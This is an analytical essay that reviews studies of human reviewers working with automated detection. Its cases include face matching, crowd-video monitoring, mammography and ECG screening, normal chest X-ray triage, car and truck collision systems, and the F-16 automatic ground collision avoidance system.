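*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) finds that people rely more on the algorithm when they are rushed. That would help if the algorithm is good, but hurt in the cases it gets wrong, which are the only reason to have a reviewer. Impostors are rarer at a border than in most experiments. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) finds that an algorithm can help people detect rare impostors but can also bias them.

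### Combining separate judgements

One way to avoid this influence is to hide the machine's answer from the reviewer. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018), people and algorithms judged the same pairs of face images separately. The people rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from strong support for the images showing the same person to strong support for their showing different people. The researchers used algorithms and earlier human results to choose difficult images from more than 9,000 photos of 507 people. Facial examiners, trained reviewers and super-recognisers were more accurate than fingerprint examiners and students, but accuracy varied widely among individuals.

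Because the judgements were independent, the researchers could combine them afterwards, and accuracy rose substantially. Howard and colleagues suggest that forensic laboratories could work this way, with a third party combining the examiner's decision and the algorithm's. Carragher and colleagues note that experiments in which people see the algorithm's answer first haven't produced comparable gains. People seem to use the answer badly enough to lose the theoretical advantage of deciding last, although no experiment described here compares the two arrangements on the same faces.

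The algorithms in that work are now outdated. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (2021) cites a test in which accuracy rose from 68% for an algorithm made in 2015 to 96% for one made in 2017. By 2024, many of the top algorithms exceeded 99.9% on standard sets of high-quality images, according to test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that Carragher and colleagues cite. If an examiner is right 90% of the time on such images, the examiner can add almost nothing to the accuracy of these algorithms under Meyer and Kuchar's ceiling.

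Poorer images and weaker products leave more room for error. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* reports NIST results for one-to-many searches. In five of eight tests, the leading algorithm failed to return the right person in about 1% of searches or fewer. In the other three, it failed in 7%, 10% and 17% of searches. Across all 274 algorithms, the failure rate ran from 0.15% to 99.99%, so readers can infer almost nothing about accuracy from the term "facial recognition" unless they know the product and the kind of image.

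People also struggle with poor images. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) points out that pictures from criminal investigations are often blurred, badly lit or incomplete, while the studies that found error rates of around 30% among professional examiners used better pictures. The paper adds that many agencies don't require reviewers of the results to have any training in face recognition.

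### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

A human reviewer may still be worth having if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) tested this in *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, using two freely available algorithms whose joint answer was right for 93.5% of face pairs. They recruited people online to judge 363 pairs that the algorithms had got wrong and 180 that the algorithms had got right. Three people judged each pair without seeing the algorithms' answer, and their average judgement counted as the human verdict.

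These small panels wrongly matched fewer than 5% of the pairs that showed different people, but failed to match about 30% of those that showed the same person. They repeated 6 (4.8%) of the algorithms' 126 false matches.

That sounds far better than the passport officers, or than Howard's volunteers, who accepted 19% of non-matching pairs even without a label. One reason is that averaging three opinions removes many individual errors. The size of the database probably matters more, since the algorithms found their lookalikes among 600 people, while the passport software searched more than a million. The claim that "people rarely produce false positives" may therefore hold for a building with a few hundred staff but not for a national database.

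Many of the algorithms' errors had similarity scores near 0.5, the midpoint between "different" and "same", so the score helped identify which pairs to check. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues calculated that having people review the 10% of pairs with scores closest to 0.5 would correct 148 errors and raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Disagreement between the two algorithms was also a useful sign that human review would help, because people found the right answer more easily when only one algorithm was wrong than when both were.

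The design resembles the baggage belt that leaves only the weaker alarms to an officer, and the result is among the more encouraging for human review, because people added something to the machine. But the researchers calculated it from separate judgements rather than testing a working system, where reviewers would know that the software's result was uncertain and might know which answer it favoured. The algorithms were also much less accurate than the best current ones. The researchers showed people only 180 of the pairs that the algorithms had judged correctly, and counted each one 28 times to make up for the small sample. Any estimate of how often reviewers would change a correct answer to a wrong one rests on those 180 pairs.

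The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. The panels were good at rejecting false matches but poor at confirming true ones. Such reviewers are valuable when a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest. In a search for a missing child, they would reject many correct matches, and it might be better to let an officer follow up every candidate.

### Watching cameras

Unlike face reviewers, who know when to look, people watching live video have to notice that something is happening. Their task is closer to Mackworth's clock test.

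Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, tested at Iowa State University whether software helps people spot abnormal behaviour in a crowd. Thirty people watched 20 minutes of video of a moving crowd and pointed out abnormal behaviour that could disturb it, which the researchers defined to include running, sitting down and walking against the flow. One group had a training session beforehand and the other didn't. Everyone watched first without help and then, two weeks later, with software that marked abnormal behaviour on the screen.

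| Average change with AI | Untrained group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents detected | +14.5 | +18.3 |
| Mistakes | +8.6 | No significant change |
| Time to respond | 1.8 seconds faster | 1.1 seconds faster |

With the software, the untrained watchers detected more incidents but also made more mistakes, roughly six more for every ten extra incidents detected. This would be expected if they had only become more willing to flag things, although their ability may also have improved. Their confidence in their decisions also rose, by 22 points on a 100-point scale. The trained group detected more incidents without a clear increase in mistakes.

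Training had a larger effect than the software. Without AI, the trained group detected about 26 more incidents than the untrained group and made 12 fewer mistakes. A security manager with money for only one might therefore choose training, but only tentatively, because each group had about 15 people.

The fixed order is a serious weakness. Everyone first did the task without the software, apparently with the same video, so some of the improvement could come from practice or from remembering where the incidents were. The researchers could have separated these effects from the software's by giving half of each group the software on the first viewing.

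Ameen and colleagues also did not report how the software performed by itself. If it marked nearly every incident with few false alarms, the watchers may have added only the mistakes. But if it raised many false alarms, the trained watchers may have been filtering them out very effectively. The results are consistent with both possibilities, so they can't support the paper's conclusion that combining AI with human oversight makes the best use of both. They show at most that people did better with the software than they had earlier without it.

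The task was also unusually busy. The trained group detected on average 29 more incidents than the untrained group when both had AI, so the 20-minute video must have contained at least 29, or about three every two minutes. A guard watching a quiet car park may wait weeks for an incident. The video was also too short to test how attention holds up over a shift.

### Do operators miss 95% after 22 minutes?

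Companies that sell video analytics often claim that operators' attention fails almost completely. In one version, an operator misses 45% of activity after 12 minutes of watching and 95% after 22 minutes. In another, an operator misses 45% after 20 minutes. If both versions come from a single measurement, at least one misquotes it. Neither means much without the number of screens, the kind of event and a definition of "activity". The definition matters because an operator has no reason to report most activity.

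The claim also fits badly with a longer experiment in which 42 professional operators watched for 90 minutes and detected about half of the target behaviours. Suppose that operators caught everything for the first 12 minutes, 55% until minute 22 and only 5% after that. If the targets were spread evenly over the session, they would have detected

$$\frac{12 + 0.55 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 68}{90} \approx 23\%$$

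of them. With the 20-minute version the figure is 27%. The professionals detected about twice as many, although the calculation generously assumes that nobody misses anything at the start.

None of the other experiments described here supports the two percentages either. The size of the vigilance decrement depends on the task, and the X-ray screeners who worked for a full hour showed no decrement. Missing half of the targets is bad enough to justify looking for help, but it doesn't show that software would miss fewer.

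## Trials in medical screening and patient monitoring

Medical screening, like guarding and baggage inspection, involves looking for a few abnormal cases among a great many normal ones. But doctors often learn what they missed, because a disease that a test misses usually goes on to cause symptoms, while guards and baggage officers seldom find out. Many screening studies also use ordinary patients at ordinary rates of disease, whereas in most of the experiments with baggage and faces, threats were far more common than in real work.

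Missed cancers are best documented in breast screening. An *interval cancer* is one found after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. About 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Not all of them are reading errors, because some tumours grow quickly or don't show on an X-ray. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists review the mammograms (breast X-rays) of 119 women with interval cancers, and the radiologists saw signs of cancer in only 37 of them (31%). The interval cancer rate therefore overstates how much readers miss, but it allows a fair comparison between two large groups of women, since invisible tumours should be equally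 common in both.

### Heart recordings without a technician

Patients with palpitations or fainting may wear a portable heart monitor for days or weeks. A technician then reviews the recording and selects episodes for a physician to see. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, tested whether AI could replace the technician.

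The study used recordings from 14,606 American patients, who had worn a heart monitor for 14 days on average between 2016 and 2019. Certified technicians had already analysed the recordings as part of normal care, using older software whose labels they could correct. The researchers ran a newer AI, DeepRhythmAI, on the same recordings, and nobody corrected its output. They then sampled 5,235 short strips in which the technicians, the AI or both had reported something. Panels of three experts, most of them cardiologists, judged the strips without knowing why each had been selected.

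The main results concern critical arrhythmias, such as a pause of at least 3.5 seconds between heartbeats:

| | Technicians with older software | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Missed critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients | 44.3 | 3.2 |
| False alarms per 1,000 days of recording | 5 | 12 |
| Sensitivity | 80.3% | 98.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 82.7% | 71.3% |

Over two weeks of monitoring, the AI would miss about 41 fewer arrhythmias per 1,000 patients than technicians would, but it would raise about 100 more false alarms. That is roughly 2.5 extra false alarms for each additional arrhythmia caught, which is a good trade if a physician can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the ECG strip. The trade is less good for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, because only 27% of the AI's alarms for it were real, compared with 68% of the technicians'.

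Johnson and colleagues compared technicians using old software with new AI working alone, so their study doesn't isolate what the technicians contribute. Technicians might have done much better with the new AI, but the study had no arm that tested this combination. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* describes a trial in which another monitoring company, iRhythm, has technicians review findings proposed by a deep-learning algorithm.

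"AI alone" is alarm-only review with a physician as the reviewer, not full automation. The AI's report would go to a physician, who would confirm the episodes it had selected and decide on treatment, but no person would review the rest of the recording. The study measured errors in what would reach the physician, not how many true alarms the physician would then dismiss.

The miss rates are also minimums, because an arrhythmia counted as missed only if the other method had found it and the panel agreed. Arrhythmias that both methods missed were not counted. Johnson and colleagues rightly say that this can't explain why the AI did better than the technicians, but the study did not follow the patients to see who later collapsed.

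Medicalgorithmics, a Polish company, makes both the AI and the monitor. At least one author is affiliated with the company, which also stores the data, though its employees did not attend the steering group's meetings. The expert panels made the study less dependent on the company's judgement. The results apply only to this AI and this type of recording, so an independent repetition with another monitor would still be valuable.

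### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram separately. If either suspects cancer, two radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to *recall* the woman for more tests. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) described the cancers found at screening, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers.

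| Per 1,000 women | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| False positives | 14 | 15 |
| Interval cancers | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The cancer detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, and the false-positive figures come from a news report by RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners. Together they imply about 19 recalls per 1,000 women with standard reading and 21 with AI support. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

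The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The result still met the trial's aim of showing that AI support was not more than 20% worse. Sensitivity rose more clearly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. But sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises whenever screening finds more, even if just as many cancers surface later. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, finding 6.4 cancers instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

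AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 extra cancers were probably tumours that the next screening round would have found, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may never have caused harm. The position paper argues that the benefit is genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. A screening programme can't tell which individual tumours would have stayed harmless, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a checkpoint finds a pistol.

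In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and no arm tested the machine alone. The trial therefore supports replacing some double reading with single reading, but not removing radiologists entirely.

### Two radiologists and an AI on the same images

ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, comes closer to a machine-alone test. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, with no reader aware of the others' answers. If any of the three suspected cancer, the case went to a consensus discussion between two radiologists. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with different combinations of first readers:

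| First readers | Flagged | Recalled after discussion | Recalled, no cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

Screening by the AI alone found 4 fewer cancers than screening by two radiologists, a difference chance could easily explain, and led to about half as many recalls. The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone but recalled 680 more healthy women, about 45 for each extra cancer. The first human reader therefore helped, mainly by finding cancers the AI had not flagged.

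Here too, "AI alone" means alarm-only review, because two radiologists discussed each case the AI flagged. They rejected 79% of its false alarms, so the hospital recalled 615 healthy women instead of 2,916. Nobody knows how many correct alarms they also rejected, because women who weren't recalled had no biopsy.

The reviewers could also tell when two colleagues had already looked at an image and seen nothing, which they could not do if the AI worked alone. Dembrower and colleagues suspect that this made reviewers more inclined to dismiss alarms raised only by the AI, and that the study therefore underestimated how many cancers the AI can detect. By the same reasoning, reviewers without those earlier readings might recall more healthy women, which would make the reduction in recalls smaller.

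The study can't compare interval cancers between the arrangements, because all the women went through the same combined procedure. Lunit, which makes the AI, partly funded the study by reimbursing the hospital's costs.

Newer paired studies go further in removing people from the first look. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) enrolled 31,301 women and compared two procedures run in parallel. Radiologists read every examination in the standard procedure. In the other, the AI cleared the low-risk examinations and radiologists read the rest, about a third of the total according to Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The summary at cancer.fr (2026) reports that cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, while recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding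 the trial's acceptable limit. Since standard readers also saw the images that the AI cleared, any cancer they found there counted as an AI miss. Cancers that both procedures missed can only appear later, as interval cancers.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compares Google's mammography AI, working alone, with the first human reader on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), using 39 months of follow-up records. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the reader, and its specificity (the share of healthy women it did not flag) was 94.3%, against 95.2%. It flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Both sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers that emerged up to three years later, many of which may have been invisible at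 the time of screening. At these rates, the AI would find about 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 women screened and flag about 9 more healthy women.

That comparison is between the AI and a single reader's first look, before any discussion. It shows that the AI can detect more than a reader does, but not that the extra alarms would lead to earlier diagnoses.

### What reviewers do with the extra alarms

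*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) also examined what happened to alarms at *arbitration*, the NHS equivalent of the consensus discussion. The study used records from 45,602 women at two NHS centres to compare the original pairs of human readers with a pair made up of the first reader and Google's AI. Where a case needed arbitration, 22 experienced readers worked in pairs to settle it. The women's later records showed which of the dismissed alarms had been right.

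The counts below follow from the study's percentages and cover the arrangement with the AI:

| | Flagged by the reader or the AI | Recalled after arbitration | Share dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 349 | 325 | 7% |
| Interval cancers | 44 | 12 | 73% |
| Cancers found at the next screening round | 80 | 19 | 76% |
| Women without cancer | about 5,300 | about 1,440 | 73% |

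The arbiters were very selective with cancers that the original screening had found, dismissing few true alarms. They dismissed true alarms for the later cancers about as often as false ones, so their second number in the break-even rule would be close to 1. The AI roughly doubled the share of interval cancers flagged at the first look, compared with two human readers, but arbitration removed almost all of this advantage. Final sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it.

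Better judgement could not have prevented all of those dismissals. The arbiters overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, and experts had recorded the tumour's position for 84. In 36 of these, the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbiters were right to reject the mark even though the woman had cancer or later developed it. In the other 48, it had marked at least one tumour correctly. Many women also had earlier mammograms, and a slow-growing cancer looks much like a harmless feature when neither has changed much over the years.

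Overall, the arbiters spared about 33 healthy women a recall for each cancer they dismissed. A programme that sent every alarm straight to recall would have recalled about 12% of healthy women rather than 3%. Few screening services could cope with that, which is a good reason for human arbitration even when it misses some cancers. However, the arbiters worked on past cases and their decisions did not affect the women's care, so they may have been more or less cautious than usual.

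Human review of AI alarms can also find cancers that normal screening misses. In a live NHS study in Scotland, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) let the normal double reading of 10,889 women finish before anyone saw the AI's results. The AI then flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had cleared. Reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that normal screening had found. Four of the 11 had already been cleared at arbitration, so an alarm can make people see something they had looked at and dismissed. It won't be clear whether the reviewers were right about the other 1,290 women until interval cancers have had three years to appear.

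### Clearing normal chest X-rays

The case for letting software clear normal images without human review is further along for chest X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that software should issue the report itself when it classifies an X-ray as normal, and that the treating clinician should be able to ask for a radiologist's opinion. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report. For some patients, the alternative to an automated report is therefore a month's wait for a radiologist, during which a tumour or infection may get worse.

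*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a study from several hospitals, finds that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays while staying very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. In its sample, 29% of the X-rays were normal, so out of 1,000 images the AI would clear about 145 and leave about 855 to radiologists. Radiologists' workload would fall further in preventive screening, where between 1% and 20% of images are abnormal, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

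An autonomous system shouldn't have to be perfect if radiologists also miss serious findings. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* gives an idea of how often they do. Software compared 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals with the radiologists' finished reports and found 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist went through these and judged 47 to be relevant misses, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35:

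- 25 were lung nodules, which can be early cancers.
- 6 were collapsed lungs, which can need urgent treatment.
- 4 were areas of lung filled with fluid or other material, often from an infection.

The confirmed miss rate was about one in 700 X-rays. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody rechecked images on which the software and the report agreed, and the outside radiologist may have dismissed some real misses. Only about one in 150 disagreements turned out to be a confirmed miss, so anyone who reviewed them every day would be prone to take them less seriously.

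Comparing the two studies' miss counts can't show whether the software is safer, because the studies cover different patients and different errors. One error is a radiologist overlooking a nodule in a sick patient's X-ray, and the other is software filing an abnormal X-ray as normal. A hospital that wants to stop reading normal images needs counts of the radiologists' and the software's misses on the same images, with critical misses listed separately from minor ones.

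### Doctors and a machine that gets worse

All these systems worked more or less as intended. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system malfunctions. They recruited 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers call them physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate.

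Each person judged four blocks of ten recordings, half of them abnormal. The AI's advice was right 90% of the time in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third, and never in the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound and the picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign of a malfunction.

Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they would have scored 90% by always agreeing with the AI, and many of the pooled experiments found a similar shortfall. In the last block, the AI was wrong in every case, and participants overruled it 58% of the time and followed it into error 42% of the time. Full automation would have scored zero in that block, but doctors without any AI would have scored higher than doctors with this one.

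Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, on the theory that people who have already formed an opinion are less inclined to accept a wrong suggestion. In the last block, this group got 52% right, against 65% for those who saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign of the expected benefit.

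Participants' first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so they could still hear the difference between a healthy and an unhealthy heart. But they changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had been told how accurate it was. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, though 18 did when asked directly about changes.

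This suggests that following the advice to judge first may protect against a faulty machine only if that first judgement counts towards the decision. In the heart-sound experiment, participants could overwrite their first answer. Readers in ScreenTrustCAD also judged without seeing the AI's answer, but they couldn't take their judgement back, and a suspicion from any reader sent the case to a discussion.

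The experiment exaggerates in some ways. An AI that is always wrong is a more unusual failure than one that misses a new type of case. The sequence was also the same for everyone, so tiredness could have affected the results, though the stable first answers make that unlikely. The participants were less experienced than many doctors who would do this work, and 46% had no professional experience. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience on the results. But experience helped a good deal in an earlier mammogram experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

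Clinicians did correct a machine in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), where a radiologist made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the mammogram:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| AI first, then a radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| One radiologist alone (average) | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
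| One radiologist, then another | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

The second reader removed over a quarter of the AI's false alarms and found slightly more cancers, which shows better accuracy rather than just a greater reluctance to recall patients. But the radiologists who read after the AI were still less accurate than the average radiologist working alone. The first and second readers may not have been equally skilled, but the results match the heart-sound experiment, in which people corrected some of a poor machine's errors and accepted the rest. A hospital that relies on doctors to notice a failing AI should therefore also check the AI's error rates centrally. Schlicker and colleagues make a similar recommendation, because a hospital or manufacturer can see shifts across thousands of patients that no single doctor would notice.

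### From the clinic to the checkpoint

The design of these studies applies to security better than their numbers do. An airport could have officers and software judge the same bags separately, open every bag that either flags, and count what each would have missed, as ScreenTrustCAD did with mammograms. It should also expect to adjust the software's threshold. When the NHS installed Google's AI at 12 sites without letting it influence care, its scores were distributed differently than in the earlier data, and the threshold needed recalibrating.

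Disease is also much more common than terrorism. About one woman in 200 in ScreenTrustCAD had a cancer that screening found, and one in 13 of the AI's flags led to a diagnosis, whereas only one in 106 alarms at the hypothetical checkpoint was real. Radiologists might not select cases as carefully in the consensus discussion if they faced that many false alarms. Screening programmes know roughly how many cancers to expect and can tell from later diagnoses when they are missing too many. Airports have no similar estimate of how many bombs to expect. Covert tests provide some known threats, but only of the kinds that the testers think of.

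Patients also cooperate by coming for standard images, and they usually want the doctor to find any abnormality. NHS programmes can send unusual cases, such as women with breast implants, to human readers, and the AI in Warren and colleagues' study excluded almost 9% of women for such reasons. A passenger with a weapon, by contrast, has reason to make the bag unusual or to make it look like bags the machine clears.

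Smugglers, unlike tumours, can learn which images nobody reads. If an airport stopped looking at the two-thirds of bags with the lowest scores, smugglers could send harmless test bags through until they knew what earns a low score, then pack weapons the same way. Weapons would become more common among the bags that officers no longer see. An error rate measured on last year's bags, however carefully, would not include that change.

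## Vehicle fleets: systems that warn against systems that act

Unlike smugglers, drivers don't study a sensor to get past it, so an error rate measured on last year's roads is a fair guide to this year's. Vehicles also allow a comparison that screening rarely does, because manufacturers have sold similar hazard detectors in two versions. One only warns the driver, who has to respond, so a person stays in the loop, while the other brakes or steers without waiting for the driver.

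### Cars that warn and cars that brake

*Forward collision warning* alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle in front. *Automatic emergency braking* applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, usually after a warning. Many manufacturers first sold both as optional extras, so researchers could compare cars of the same model with and without them.

In *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, Cicchino (2017) studied police-reported crashes per insured vehicle-year in 22 states from 2010 to 2014, adjusting for other factors that affect crash risk. She did the work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. The study also includes two Volvo models with a system that braked at speeds up to 19 mph (about 30 km/h) without warning the driver first. Because the system was standard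 on both models, Cicchino compared them with other luxury cars and SUVs of similar size.

| Change in crash rate | Warning alone | Low-speed braking, no warning | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hits the vehicle in front | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Car hits the vehicle in front, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Another vehicle hits the car from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

For every 100 times that cars without these systems hit the vehicle ahead, cars with a warning do so 73 times and cars that also brake do so 50 times. An earlier version of the analysis, *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Cicchino, 2016), put the reductions at 23% and 39% and found no clear effect of the warning alone on rear-end crashes with injuries. The sizes of the reductions depend on the analysis, but automatic braking did better in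 both versions. The Volvo system also did better than a warning, although it worked only at low speeds.

People who pay extra for a safety system may already be more careful drivers. That would exaggerate the benefit of both versions, so it matters less when comparing them. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the 27% and 50% figures may come largely from different vehicle models, with different sensors and buyers.

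The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers and the US government pool data, has much larger numbers. Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, describe its 2022 study, which linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states. They had no reliable record of how far people drove each car, so they used a method called quasi-induced exposure. Being hit from behind is mostly bad luck, and the number of times it happens to a group of cars roughly reflects how much those cars are on the road. The researchers therefore compared how often cars struck another vehicle with how often another vehicle struck them:

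$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{striking} / \text{struck, with the system}}{\text{striking} / \text{struck, without it}}$$

By this measure, a warning alone reduced rear-end crashes by 16% (interval 13% to 20%), and a warning with automatic braking reduced them by 49% (48% to 50%). For crashes with injuries, the figures were 19% and 53%.

The narrow intervals make these results look more certain than they are. The method assumes that the system doesn't change how often a car is struck, but Cicchino's table suggests that it does. If Cicchino had used the same method, the 27% reduction for warning alone would have been 16% (1 − 0.73/0.87), and the 50% reduction for warning and braking would have been 58% (1 − 0.50/1.20). If the cars in the PARTS data were struck as often as Cicchino's were, the reductions would be about 27% and 39%. Automatic braking would still be ahead, but by 12 percentage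 points instead of 33.

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) extends the data to 98 million vehicles. Automatic braking again reduced rear-end crashes by about 49%, and the reduction rose from 44% for older systems to 53% for newer ones. The researchers no longer estimated the effect of warnings alone because few newer cars have a warning without automatic braking, so the comparison can't be repeated on current cars. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced crashes with them by only 8.5%.

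The 2025 data do include another pair of systems, for cars that drift out of their lane. Cars that only warned the driver had no significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road. Cars that also steered back had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer of those with moderate or worse injuries. PARTS knew which systems each car had, but not whether the driver had switched them off, so the result for warnings may include many cars with the warnings off.

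### Trucks, where the warning did as well

In heavy trucks, automatic braking had no such advantage. *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems* (Teoh, 2021) used mileage and video from large trucks on US limited-access highways between 2017 and 2019. Trucks with only a warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than trucks with neither system, and those with automatic braking had 41% fewer.

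The video also shows what the systems did before the crashes that still happened. The warning had sounded in 31% of them, and the automatic braking system had intervened in 43%, sometimes only with a warning. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often each system reacted and how often that was enough:

| Per 100 rear-end crashes expected without a system | Warning alone | Automatic braking |
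|---|---|---|
| Prevented | 44 | 41 |
| Happened although the system reacted | 17 | 25 |
| Happened without any reaction from the system | 39 | 34 |
| Prevented, as a share of those where the system reacted | 72% | 62% |

The estimate attributes the whole difference in crash rates to the systems. On that assumption, truck drivers who heard a warning avoided the crash nearly three times out of four, so automatic braking could add little. The larger loss came from hazards that the system never reacted to, and automating the response can't help with those.

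Truck drivers may respond better than car drivers because they are professionals, and a motorway usually gives a longer view of the traffic ahead. Both factors would reduce the share of threats in the delay formula for which a human response comes too late. A loaded truck also needs a long distance to stop, so braking at the last moment may only soften the impact. With both systems, trucks lost on average more than half their speed between the intervention and the collision, a benefit that a count of crashes leaves out.

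The fleets may also have differed in other ways. Trucks with only a warning system had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, while those with automatic braking had 12% fewer, and Teoh suspects that some trucks had additional safety systems. Such differences could easily hide a small advantage for either version. Teoh also points out that some warning systems can be added to existing trucks, so a fleet owner could protect more vehicles sooner and for less money.

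### Fighters that pull up by themselves

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. According to Air Force Magazine, engineers had put six successive warning systems on the F-16, but Amy Burns, who managed the later automatic system at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), told the magazine that the accident rate per flying hour had not changed. Unconscious pilots can't respond to a warning, and conscious pilots got so many premature warnings that they ignored the systems or switched them off.

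Burns doesn't give the accident figures, and she had a stake in the replacement. Her account also doesn't rule out that the warnings saved some pilots while the flying became more dangerous. But her two reasons are plausible, and the second is the cry-wolf effect.

The replacement, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, entered service on F-16s in September 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it.

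Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. That order makes sense for a fighter. A needless pull-up can spoil an attack or cause a collision with another aircraft in close formation, and pilots who had switched off annoying warnings would have even more reason to switch off a system that took the controls from them.

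Timing made this order workable. A warning has to leave the pilot time to react, so it must sound while the aircraft is still in a position that pilots sometimes choose. An automatic system can wait longer. In tests, pilots flew at the ground from many angles and did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. Burns's team set the system to act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. Pilots hardly ever get that close on purpose, so waiting separates dangerous dives from intended ones far better than an early warning can. Acting this late also makes the override nearly useless at that moment, as with an emergency brake in a car.

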